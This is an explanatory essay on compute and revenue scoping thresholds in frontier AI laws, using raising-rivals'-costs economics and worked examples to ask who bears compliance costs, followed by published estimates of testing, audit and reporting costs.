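# Compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI law, and who bears the compliance costs

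## Who frontier AI laws cover and why the line matters

Frontier AI laws put safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that power ChatGPT or Claude. The European Union, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) now have such laws. Each law's duties apply only above a set level, called a scoping threshold. These thresholds are mostly based on rough measures of size: the amount of computing used to build a model, the cost of training it, or the developer's revenue.

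Supporters argue that such a line spares small firms. California legislators gave "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as one aim in the opening findings of SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, endorsed the bill partly because it exempts start-ups and smaller companies, which Anthropic thinks are less likely to build powerful models. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with US state governments, told WIRED of the laws' $500 million revenue threshold, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold."

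Critics argue that the rules favour the leading laboratories and burden those trying to catch up. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of driving a state "regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He calls this regulatory capture, claiming that Anthropic plays up the dangers of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily obey, and that start-ups and open-source developers then drop out (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Fortune, 2026). By the autumn of 2026 Sacks was also objecting to the threshold of 10^25 operations in Anthropic's draft federal bill, which he wrote in a post would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall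 St., 2026).

### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, computers feed the model data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. They do this through arithmetic, and the usual kind of arithmetic operation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations in the run.

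That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of the A100, an Nvidia processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Ten thousand of them would take a little over five weeks to perform 10^25 operations and about a year to perform 10^26, assuming they ran at full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach.

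Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25. In his complaint about the federal draft, Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

A fixed compute threshold also covers more of the industry each year as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes around twenty months. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first used that threshold in a 2023 executive order. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 critique from the Center for Data Innovation, cites a projection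 by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### What each kind of threshold measures

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI in September 2024. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares a quantity with a set value and gives entities above that value more scrutiny than those below it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold imposes a sharp cutoff even though most risks vary continuously, and that it has to rest on what regulators can measure, even when they can't measure the risk itself. By default, they advise choosing a quantity that matches the purpose of the law.

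Training compute serves as a proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler argue that models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and that better models can do more harm in the wrong hands and attract more users who depend on them. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, and the companies that rent them chips can check the figure. Because compute tracks spending, Heim and Koessler expect a compute threshold to exempt less well-funded developers. But they add that as chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, developers with less money will be able to reach any fixed threshold.

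A training-cost test measures what a developer spends to train a model. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a $100 million test, and so did the first version of New York's law. New York later dropped its test, and no frontier AI law now in force uses training cost as its only test or as a required second test. Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost hard to calibrate across developers.

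The revenue test is meant to measure a firm's ability to pay. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the test aims to reach "well-resourced" developers, and that the department is responsible for recommending, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. Sales are a rough guide to resources, though. A laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal bills, points out that such a laboratory could train a frontier model and have no obligations under a law whose only size test is revenue. A revenue test can also overstate a firm's resources, since a developer with $600 million in sales and a computing bill three times as large counts as big but may have very little money to spare.

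On compute, the advice of Bommasani and colleagues is plain: do not use it alone. Their reasons are mostly technical.

- Models that handle text, images or video need very different amounts of compute.
- Efficiency gains would force frequent updates of the number.
- Compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how widely people use a model.
- Developers have been moving computing from training to the moment when a model answers a question, where a training threshold misses it.
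- Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), which complicates the count.

The group concludes that if lawmakers use compute at all, it works best as an easy first filter for picking out developers for a closer look. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds much more strongly, recommend the same role.

Bommasani and colleagues are nearly as wary of tests of company size. By head count, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could all qualify as fairly small businesses, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that a small entity can build a very influential model. A size test can also cover a very large established company that is only experimenting with AI. The group accepts that an exemption by head count or revenue may suit a law meant to encourage start-ups. For safety, they find tests of a model's dangerous abilities, or of its effect on the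 public, more promising. But a developer learns the results of these tests only once the model exists, and few evaluations are yet trusted enough to carry legal weight.

SB 53 adopted key elements of that report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It follows the advice on scope only in part. It adds a second test to compute, but that test is company revenue, the kind of measure the group had cautioned against. Using both tests excludes a large company that does only a little AI work, since it has trained nothing above 10^26 operations. But a small company whose model turns out to be dangerous gets the lighter duties or none.

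### The rules so far

New York and Illinois have copied California's two thresholds. In all three states, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. New York's governor signed one version of its law in December 2025 and an amended version with this wording in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates for Illinois.

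The EU has no revenue test for these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two compute thresholds, a lower one that helps identify general-purpose models and a higher one above which the Commission presumes a model carries systemic risk. South Korea combines compute with other criteria, including state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

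| Place | Test | Value | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Training compute (indicative) | Above 10^23 FLOP | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Training compute (developer may contest) | Above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California | Training compute, then revenue for the heavier duties | Above 10^26 FLOP; above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
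| South Korea | Training compute with further criteria | Above 10^26 FLOP | 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year |
| New York | Same as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The Korean case shows that a law's effect depends on more than its compute threshold. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no model anywhere met its criteria. Grok 3 had passed 10^26 operations almost a year earlier, so either the law's further criteria excluded it or officials were counting differently. The consequences of crossing a threshold also matter, and Korea caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,300), which gives firms little to fear.

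### Duties and the shape of their cost

Covered developers face fairly similar duties from one law to the next. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that frontier AI rules have converged on how to govern but still diverge on whom and what to cover. The duties fall into three groups. Evaluations are tests and risk assessments that show whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Documentation and reporting include published safety frameworks, reports on each new model, and notices to the government after a serious incident. Security means protecting the model's parameters, and in the EU the physical infrastructure too, from theft and tampering.

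Much of this work, such as evaluating a new model, is a fixed cost, meaning that it hardly grows with a firm's sales. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large frontier developers also pay the running costs of the state's new AI office in pro rata shares. That burden will be proportional to revenue if the state uses revenue to set the shares.

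Thresholds also create a cliff, a jump in duties and therefore in cost when a firm crosses the line. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue needs no audit, but one with $501 million does, and must also write and publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Some duties, such as incident reporting, apply on both sides of the revenue line, so the jump is smaller than it could be.

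If crossing a threshold adds enough obligations, firms may stay just below it. The evidence would be bunching, an unusual number of firms or models just under the threshold. A developer might end a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, or delay a sale until January. Heim and Koessler doubt that developers would benefit from avoiding a compute threshold, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. The Center for Data Innovation is less sure, since distillation and similar techniques let a developer derive a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Bunching would be hard to detect while so few developers train models of this size, because a gap or cluster among a few dozen models could easily be chance.

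### Which small firms?

"Small" can describe companies in very different positions, and much of the dispute between Anthropic and Sacks comes from using the word for different kinds of companies.

Most AI companies are far below every frontier threshold. They build products on other people's models or train modest ones of their own. Fernandez's remark about start-ups holds well enough for these companies for now, but Sacks's "eventually" is a prediction that the thresholds will come to cover them. Whether he is right depends on how fast training gets cheaper and whether lawmakers change the thresholds.

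A much smaller set of firms just behind the leaders has crossed a compute line or soon will, with sales that are a fraction of the biggest laboratories'. Some of them are start-ups. WIRED replied to Fernandez that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, so a handful of promising start-ups could arguably meet the threshold. The main issues for these firms are how heavy the duties are relative to their income and whether compliance slows the next model. A revenue tier could give them lighter duties while they grow, but the lighter tier may be almost empty. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a federal draft with tiers at $50 million and $500 million, observes that basically every developer today is either "large" or outside the draft.

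The leading companies also bear compliance costs, but they may lose less than their rivals, or even gain, depending on how the shared cost affects prices and market shares. Their extra cost is probably modest. According to Anthropic, SB 53 formalises practices that it and many other frontier companies already follow, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted similar approaches. That fits Sacks's suspicion, since a firm loses little by backing a rule it already follows. It fits the supporters' account equally well, since a legislature looking for workable safety rules would naturally start from what the leading companies do. We can therefore learn little about who bears the cost from the companies' motives.

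## How a shared cost can help the larger firm

A law that costs every developer the same amount can still leave some of them better off than before. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", where a firm gains by increasing its competitors' costs even if its own rise too. The idea grew out of antitrust law, where lawyers had long worried about predatory pricing, in which a big firm cuts its prices until its rivals give up. Frontier AI laws raise a similar worry because a company can ask the legislature for a rule that both it and its competitors must obey.

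### A dominant firm and its small rivals

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, built the first formal model of how a shared cost can help the larger firm. The model has one dominant firm and a "fringe" of small competitors. A fringe firm is too small to move the market price, so it keeps producing until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals that price. The dominant firm works out how much the fringe will supply at each price and serves the remaining demand, which economists call its residual demand.

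Now suppose a new rule raises everyone's costs. The fringe firms supply less at any given price, so more customers are left for the dominant firm, and it can sell its old output at a higher price than before. But it has to obey the rule too. Salop and Scheffman's condition for the rule to pay is

ΔP > ΔAC

where ΔP is the rise in the price the dominant firm can charge for its old output, and ΔAC is the rise in its own average cost at that output. In words, the price has to go up by more than the firm's own cost per unit. The reason is simple arithmetic, since profit is price minus average cost, times output. If the firm then adjusts its output it can usually do better still. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary: as Scheffman and Higgins, in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, point out, a strategy can fail it at the old output and still be profitable at some other output.

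How far the price can rise depends on the buyers and on the fringe. Write ΔMC for the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, e for the price elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1%), f for the same measure of the fringe's supply, and s for the dominant firm's market share. Then

ΔP = ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))

If a dominant firm has 60% of the market, the demand elasticity is 1 and the fringe supply elasticity is 5, the formula gives two thirds. A rule that adds $3 per unit to the fringe's marginal cost then lets the dominant firm charge $2 more. The firm gains if the rule adds less than $2 per unit to its own average cost. If buyers are much more sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 4, the price can rise by only $1.

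This strategy has advantages over predatory pricing. A firm that sells below cost loses money at once, and loses more than its victims because it sells more. It then has to hope to recover the loss after they leave. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they stay in the market. It may also spend little. Salop and Scheffman mention a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". That resembles the charge against the leading AI laboratories, which already follow most of the practices that the new laws require. But a low ΔAC is only half of the condition. The rule must also raise the price, which in this model it does by raising what rivals pay for each extra unit they produce.

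A rule that raises rivals' costs does not always hurt those rivals or their customers. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, show that the market price can fall if the rule makes the fringe's supply much more sensitive to price. The fringe can also earn higher profits if the market price rises enough to more than offset its higher costs. In that case, they note, "collusive" can describe the conduct better than "predatory".

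### The coal case

The classic example comes from American coal mining. In 1950 the mineworkers' union and the coal operators signed a national wage agreement. A small partnership, Phillips Brothers Coal Company, later claimed that the union and the large operators had used the agreement to get rid of small mines. The claim reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965).

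According to Phillips, both sides thought the industry produced too much coal and agreed to solve the problem by eliminating the smaller companies. The union would stop resisting mechanisation and help finance it. Wages would rise as machines made the miners more productive, and the union would demand the same increases from small companies whether or not they had machines.

The economist Oliver Williamson analysed the case in 1968. Large mines relied more on machinery and small ones more on labour, so an industry-wide wage rise raised the small mines' costs more. If wages are 60% of costs at a small mine and 30% at a large one (invented figures), a 20% wage rise adds 12% to the small mine's costs and 6% to the large one's. The price of coal may then rise by enough to leave the large mine better off. *A strategic approach to wage rates as barrier to entry*, which recasts Williamson's argument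 in game theory, finds that high wages can keep entrants out even when all firms use identical technology.

A jury believed Phillips and set its damages at $90,000, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back, so its opinion does not prove that the plot existed. The court held that a union loses its exemption from antitrust law if it agrees with one group of employers to impose wages on their competitors. But it also held that the companies and the union acted lawfully when they jointly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal power agency, even if they did so to destroy competitors. On that reasoning, AI companies that lobby for a costly law do not generally break American antitrust law, whatever their motives.

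A later German case is closer to AI regulation because the state made the cost binding on everyone. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed (Labor) Costs*, Heitzler and Wey study wage contracts that a leading firm negotiates with a union and the law then extends to the whole industry. Their main case is the postal company Deutsche Post. They find that minimum wages set this way are an effective way to keep competitors out.

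### Why fixed costs work differently

A mine pays more in wages for each extra ton of coal, but most duties in frontier AI laws impose fixed costs. This difference changes the argument considerably.

A firm chooses its output by comparing the revenue from one more unit with the cost of making it. A fixed cost for evaluations or audits changes neither, so the firm keeps its price and output the same and pays the cost out of profit. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the change in price (ΔP) is zero and the change in average cost (ΔAC) is positive, so the dominant firm loses profit, as the other firms do.

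This holds only while the same firms remain in the market. A firm stays only if its earnings there cover the fixed costs it could avoid by leaving, which economists call its participation constraint. If compliance costs push a firm below that level, it leaves or never enters, and the remaining firms have fewer competitors. Some writers on AI treat this as the normal result. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), for example, cites the view that compliance costs can reinforce concentration. Whether they do depends on how much the remaining firms gain from the exit compared with what they pay to comply.

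Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, worked out a general condition. They list compliance costs among their examples, on the ground that such costs typically do not depend on output. Let π(n) be each firm's gross profit, before fixed costs, when n firms compete. Suppose one of these firms can raise the fixed costs of all of them to a level that just drives out one competitor. Hviid and Olczak prove that this pays for the firm, as long as it stays in the market itself, if π is convex in n. Convexity here means that each additional competitor reduces profit per firm by less than the one before:

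π(n−1) − π(n) > π(n) − π(n+1)

The proof is short.

1. Before anyone raises costs, n firms are in the market and there is no room for another. So the fixed cost F is at least π(n+1).
2. Each firm's net profit, π(n) − F, is therefore at most π(n) − π(n+1).
3. One firm now raises everyone's fixed cost to π(n). With n firms in the market nobody would earn anything, so one leaves.
4. Each survivor earns π(n−1) − π(n). By convexity this is more than π(n) − π(n+1), and so more than it earned before.

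Most standard models of competition among a few firms meet the condition. Each extra competitor reduces total profit and splits it into more shares, and both effects are strongest when there are few firms. The surviving firm can gain even if its fixed cost rises by more than its rivals' does, which is rarely true of costs that vary with output. It may also be less efficient than the firm it excludes, provided the difference is not too large.

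The assumptions are fairly strict. All firms are identical at the start, except that one of them has the power to raise costs. It uses that power before the firms choose their prices or quantities, and everyone knows how large the increase is. The fixed costs are avoidable, meaning a firm stops paying them if it stops producing. The firm that raised costs does not leave. Hviid and Olczak defend this last assumption by arguing that no firm would raise its own costs and then quit, so rivals that see the increase will expect the firm to stay, and one of them will leave.

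Some of this fits AI poorly. A laboratory cannot set its competitors' costs by itself; it can only lobby a legislature that has its own aims and hears from many others. Much of a developer's fixed cost is also sunk, because leaving the market does not recover the money spent on a finished training run. Hviid and Olczak note that firms with sunk costs may prefer to stay and lose money for a while. Such firms may also start to compete less fiercely so that all of them can survive, and in an experiment Hviid and Olczak cite, sellers with large fixed costs signaled prices to one another. However, a company can still avoid the compliance cost of a model it has not yet trained, and that is the cost that matters when it decides whether to build the next one.

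### A worked example

Whether a shared cost helps the larger firm depends on the size of the cost and on who is exempt, as a simple example can show. In the Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the market price. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and firms have only fixed costs. With n firms, each sells 12/(n+1) units at a price of 12/(n+1), so its profit before fixed costs is 144/(n+1)^2. A single firm earns 36, two firms earn 16 each, three earn 9 each and four earn 5.76 each. Profit per firm falls by 20, then 7, then 3.24 as firms are added, so it is convex in the number of firms.

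Two large firms have fixed costs of 6 each, and a small firm has fixed costs of 7.5 because it has less experience or pays more for its equipment. Each firm earns 9 before fixed costs, so all three can operate, with a profit of 3 for each large firm and 1.5 for the small one.

A law now adds a compliance cost of 2 to each firm. If all three stayed, the large firms would earn 1 each and the small one would lose 0.5. So the small firm leaves, gross profit rises to 16 for each of the other two, and each then earns 16 − 6 − 2 = 8.

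| Law | Firms in the market | Net profit of each large firm | Net profit of the small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cost of 2 for all | 2 | 8 | 0 (leaves) |
| Cost of 2, small firm exempt | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cost of 0.05 for all | 3 | 2.95 | 1.45 |

If the small firm is exempt, no firm leaves the market. The large firms pay 2 each and get nothing back, so each one's profit falls to 1. If the cost is only 0.05, the small firm can pay it and still cover its costs, so prices don't change and every firm loses a little profit. The small firm loses 3.3% of its profit and a large firm loses 1.7%, but that difference alone does not help the large firms.

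The range of costs that helps the large firms has limits at both ends. If the cost is below 1.5, the small firm stays. From 1.5 up to 3, the small firm is the only one that can't cover its costs in a market of three. Above 3, none of the firms can, and these figures don't determine which one leaves. A surviving firm would still earn more than before the law at any cost below 7. The large firms can also gain from a law that costs them more than it costs the small firm. If they pay 2.9 each and the small firm pays 2, the small firm still leaves, and each large firm's profit still rises from 3 to 7.1.

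The gains in this example are large for two reasons. The first is that there are few firms. If a market shrinks from eleven firms to ten, gross profit per firm rises only from 1 to 1.19. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) similarly states that in Cournot markets most of the change comes between monopoly and a small group of firms, and little between ten firms and twenty-five. It describes several layers of the AI industry, including access to frontier models, as much closer to that small group than to perfect competition. So if a law drove out a serious frontier competitor, the remaining laboratories could gain a good deal.

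The other is that no new firm can match the large firms' costs. If a third company with fixed costs of 6 appeared after the small firm left, it would enter because it would earn 9 − 6 − 2 = 1, and each large firm's profit would fall back to 1. A compliance cost gives lasting protection only against rivals that were already weaker. It would not much deter an established technology company with its own chips and customers.

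### What firms would pay for a rule

If a rule can be worth that much, some firms should be willing to spend money to get it, and others to stop it. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats regulation as a kind of auction between producers who would gain from a proposed rule and producers who would lose. Each side bids by spending money on lobbying, litigation, commissioned reports and campaign contributions, or by credibly threatening to do so.

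In the version they find most interesting, A wins if it gains more than B loses, so a rule passes exactly when it raises the industry's total profits. In the worked example, the two large firms together gain 10 from a universal cost of 2 and the small firm loses 1.5, so the large firms would win easily. No firm would bid for the cost of 0.05, since it makes every firm poorer, and the large firms would bid against a cost of 2 that exempted the small one.

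A group that has to pay what it bids for a rule also looks for one that does its opponents little harm for each dollar it gains. Salop and colleagues compare a rule that brings A 100 and costs B 80 with one that brings A 90 and costs B 50. If a threat to spend is enough to win, A prefers the first. If A must spend as much as B stands to lose, it keeps 20 from the first and 40 from the second, so it prefers the second.

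An established competitor has already sunk money into the business, so it would lose a lot from being pushed out and will fight hard to stay. A company that has not yet entered has much less to lose. But new supply from an entrant lowers the price just as much as new supply from an existing rival, so keeping entrants out is, in the paper's phrase, a "better buy" for A. In AI, this would mean that the rules most attractive to the leaders are the ones that stop the next serious laboratory before it exists and has lobbyists to oppose them.

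Salop and colleagues leave the public out of their auction model because they assume consumers are too hard to organise, and they also set aside other institutional details. That may suit a little-noticed technical rule, but frontier AI bills attract safety groups, researchers, unions and many journalists. The model is therefore more useful for showing who has a stake than for predicting which bills will pass.

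### Effects, motives and benefits

None of this shows that any company supports an AI law in order to hurt its rivals. Salop and colleagues say that a regulation may both serve consumers and enrich a group of producers, so evidence for one explanation does not refute the other. Their theory is more useful for ruling out the motive of hurting rivals than for proving it. We can rule it out if a law could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring monopoly profits.

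Bad motives do not prove harmful effects either. Scheffman worked on a Federal Trade Commission antitrust investigation of the American oil industry. Lawyers there suspected that the largest oil companies were squeezing independent petrol sellers. According to Scheffman and Higgins, the companies often worried about the independents in their documents and hinted at shutting them out. But the independents' market share was growing, partly because the big companies were selling them surplus fuel. Scheffman's lesson was to check the basic facts first. In AI, that means checking how smaller developers fare before drawing strong conclusions from lobbying records.

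Harm to a competitor also differs from harm to competition. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, propose that courts first ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises rivals' costs, and then whether this lets the firm raise its price above the competitive level. They wrote about contracts with suppliers, but the steps also suit a statute. If a small laboratory leaves the market and four or five strong ones keep undercutting each other, customers may be little affected.

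Even when prices rise, the rule may be worth it. In the worked example, the price goes from 3 to 4 when the small firm leaves. Buyers lose 8.5, counting both the higher price and the purchases they no longer make. The small firm loses 1.5 and the large firms gain 10, so the gains and losses happen to sum to zero, and any reduction in the risk of a disaster is a net benefit. Buyers and the small firm still bear the cost while the large firms profit, but buyers would also be better off if the safety benefit were worth more than 8.5 to them. The cost theory leaves out that benefit, so it can help a legislature work out who bears the cost of a law, but not whether to pass it.

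The leaders may also bear costs that their rivals avoid, such as the cost of meeting the heavier duties in the state laws. The first company to test for a new danger has to work out how to do it, and later ones can copy the method from its published safety framework. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model an established developer that chooses how much technical information to publish. Openness makes its own model cheaper for business customers to adapt, but can also make a newcomer's model easier to adopt. A safety framework reveals much less than the tools and configurations they consider, so this effect is probably small under the present laws. Still, it counts against the theory that disclosure rules protect incumbents.

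### Three tests for a threshold law

The outcomes in the worked example differ because of three facts: whether the law costs enough to change firms' decisions to enter or leave the market, which firms are exempt, and which firms are just above the threshold. One can look up, or at least estimate, these facts for a real law.

Whether a compliance cost changes which firms enter or leave the market depends on how it compares with the margin by which the weakest covered firm's earnings exceed its avoidable fixed costs. The cost as a share of revenue is a poor guide. A cost of 1% of revenue matters little to a company with healthy profits, but it could force out one that barely breaks even. For the many AI developers that depend on investors' money, the margin depends on expected earnings, and they continue as long as investors believe that later earnings will cover the costs. A few million dollars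 a year seems unlikely to deter an investor about to put billions into a laboratory. A legal duty that delayed a model by several months might, because a late model earns less, so delay should count as part of the cost.

An exemption protects a small firm from the cost and takes away the large firms' gain. In the example, it turns each large firm's gain of 5 into a loss of 2. A company that wanted to use a law against its small rivals would therefore have to oppose the exemption or get the threshold lowered. This makes Anthropic's support for exempting start-ups some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, though it is weaker than it looks, because most start-ups are the laboratories' customers and a laboratory loses nothing when its customers are exempt. Support for exempting companies that train competing models would be stronger evidence.

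The leaders would also benefit if smaller firms stayed just below the threshold. If the small firm in the example would lose its exemption by growing, growing is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 2 in extra profit. A rival that stays small for this reason still competes, but it puts less pressure on the leaders than it would if it grew.

Firms just large enough to be covered have the full duties and usually the thinnest margins, so if a law drives any firm out, it will probably be one of them. In the example, the duty costs the same wherever the threshold is set, but each large firm's profit rises to 8 if the small firm is covered and falls to 1 if it is exempt. As training runs grow, a firm can cross the threshold without any change in the law.

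## What compliance costs a frontier developer

Whether a law pushes any developer out of the market depends on how much it costs to obey, and published estimates of that cost are rough. Testing, outside audits and paperwork together cost each developer an estimated several hundred thousand to a few million dollars a year, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. Strong security and delayed releases could cost far more, but they are hard to price and most estimates leave them out.

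Who bears the cost of compliance depends partly on how that cost grows. A developer pays some costs once, however many models it trains, such as setting up a system for reporting incidents. It pays others for each model, such as writing a report on that model's risks. Other costs rise with capability, because a more capable model needs longer tests and stronger protection. The one-time costs are heaviest, relative to income, for a developer with a single model and few customers, while the costs that rise with capability fall first on the developers with the most capable models.

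### Testing and audits

Internal evaluation mostly needs people. Researchers design the tests, red teamers try to get past the model's safeguards, specialists in biology or cybersecurity judge whether its answers would really help a criminal, and managers and lawyers use the results to decide whether to release it. The developer also needs computing power to run the model many times. Hiring the team and building the tests is mostly a cost per firm, while running the tests is a cost per model. The cost of running them rises with the model's capability, because a weak model fails the dangerous tasks quickly, while experts may need to probe a strong one for weeks before anyone can say what it can't do.

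Outside auditors sell the same skills, and they also take up the developer's staff time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of audit and gives a rough price for each. At the lowest level, which might cost $300,000 to $600,000, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system through its API, reading a limited set of internal documents and interviewing key staff. At the next level, for $1 million or more, they spend months repeating a sample of the developer's own tests and checking how the company makes safety decisions in practice. The top two levels involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues consider all these prices very uncertain, the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

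They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. If a legislature followed that advice, those companies would pay perhaps two or three times as much as the developers behind them. Within each level, though, the price depends mostly on the work involved. A company with many models and data centres gives the auditors more to examine, so it would probably pay more, but not in proportion to its revenue.

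Audits are a cost of regulation only where a law requires them. California's SB 53 does not require annual outside audits, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have. Illinois will require them from 2028.

### Documents and deadlines

Documentation needs lawyers, writers and some time from the researchers who know the model. SB 53 creates fixed costs for each firm and for each model. According to DLA Piper (2025), a developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so a company that releases models often has more to write. In the EU, a developer that signs the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, sends regulators a report on each model before putting it on the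 market, as BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

Incident reporting costs money even in a year without incidents. The EU deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* also lists a ten-day deadline if a model is responsible for a death. To meet a two-day deadline, a developer needs someone on call who can recognise an incident and has the authority to report it. Each developer bears this basic cost regardless of how many users it has. The rest of the work grows with the number of users, since more use produces more suspicious events to check.

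American estimates of this kind of work are in hours. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the hours by 15 and gets 333 per company, about two months' work for one person. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours. Several trade groups told the department that its total was much too low. One of them, CCIA (2024), also asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions.

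Complying with New York's RAISE bill would have taken more work. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) estimates 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $214,000 to $562,000 in the first year and $56,000 to $320,000 in each later year. These estimates are for the June 2025 version of the bill, which included outside audits and five years of record-keeping, so they do not describe the law that New York finally adopted.

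These hours are also weak evidence, because Rinehart got them by asking leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate the work. For the federal reporting rule, the same method produced 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. A fourfold spread on one short rule suggests the estimates were mostly guesses, and Rinehart offers them only as a rough check. Official estimates have a poor record too. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

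Rinehart was arguing against the New York bill, yet the estimate comes to about one full-time employee. If paperwork were the only cost, it would be unlikely to make any serious frontier developer give up.

### The Future Society's calculation

An older estimate, the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, compares the cost of compliance with the cost of the model. It was published in December 2023, while EU negotiators were still settling the AI Act. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which it chose because it was the most demanding version under negotiation, and counted three items.

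- For internal evaluations, it assumed five extra employees for three months at San Francisco salaries: three in operations and law at €200,000 a year, and two researchers or red teamers at about €425,000. That comes to €362,500 for a model trained with 10^24 operations. It assumed that each tenfold increase in compute makes the tests a third longer, which raises the cost to about €644,000 at 10^26.
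- For outside evaluation, it assumed ten days of expert work a month at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000 and some of the developer's own staff time. A normal evaluation takes one month, and one at 10^26 takes three. It also allowed for models that fail and need a second evaluation, with a chance of failure that rises from 10% at 10^24 to 90% at 10^26. The expected cost goes from about €101,000 to €410,000.
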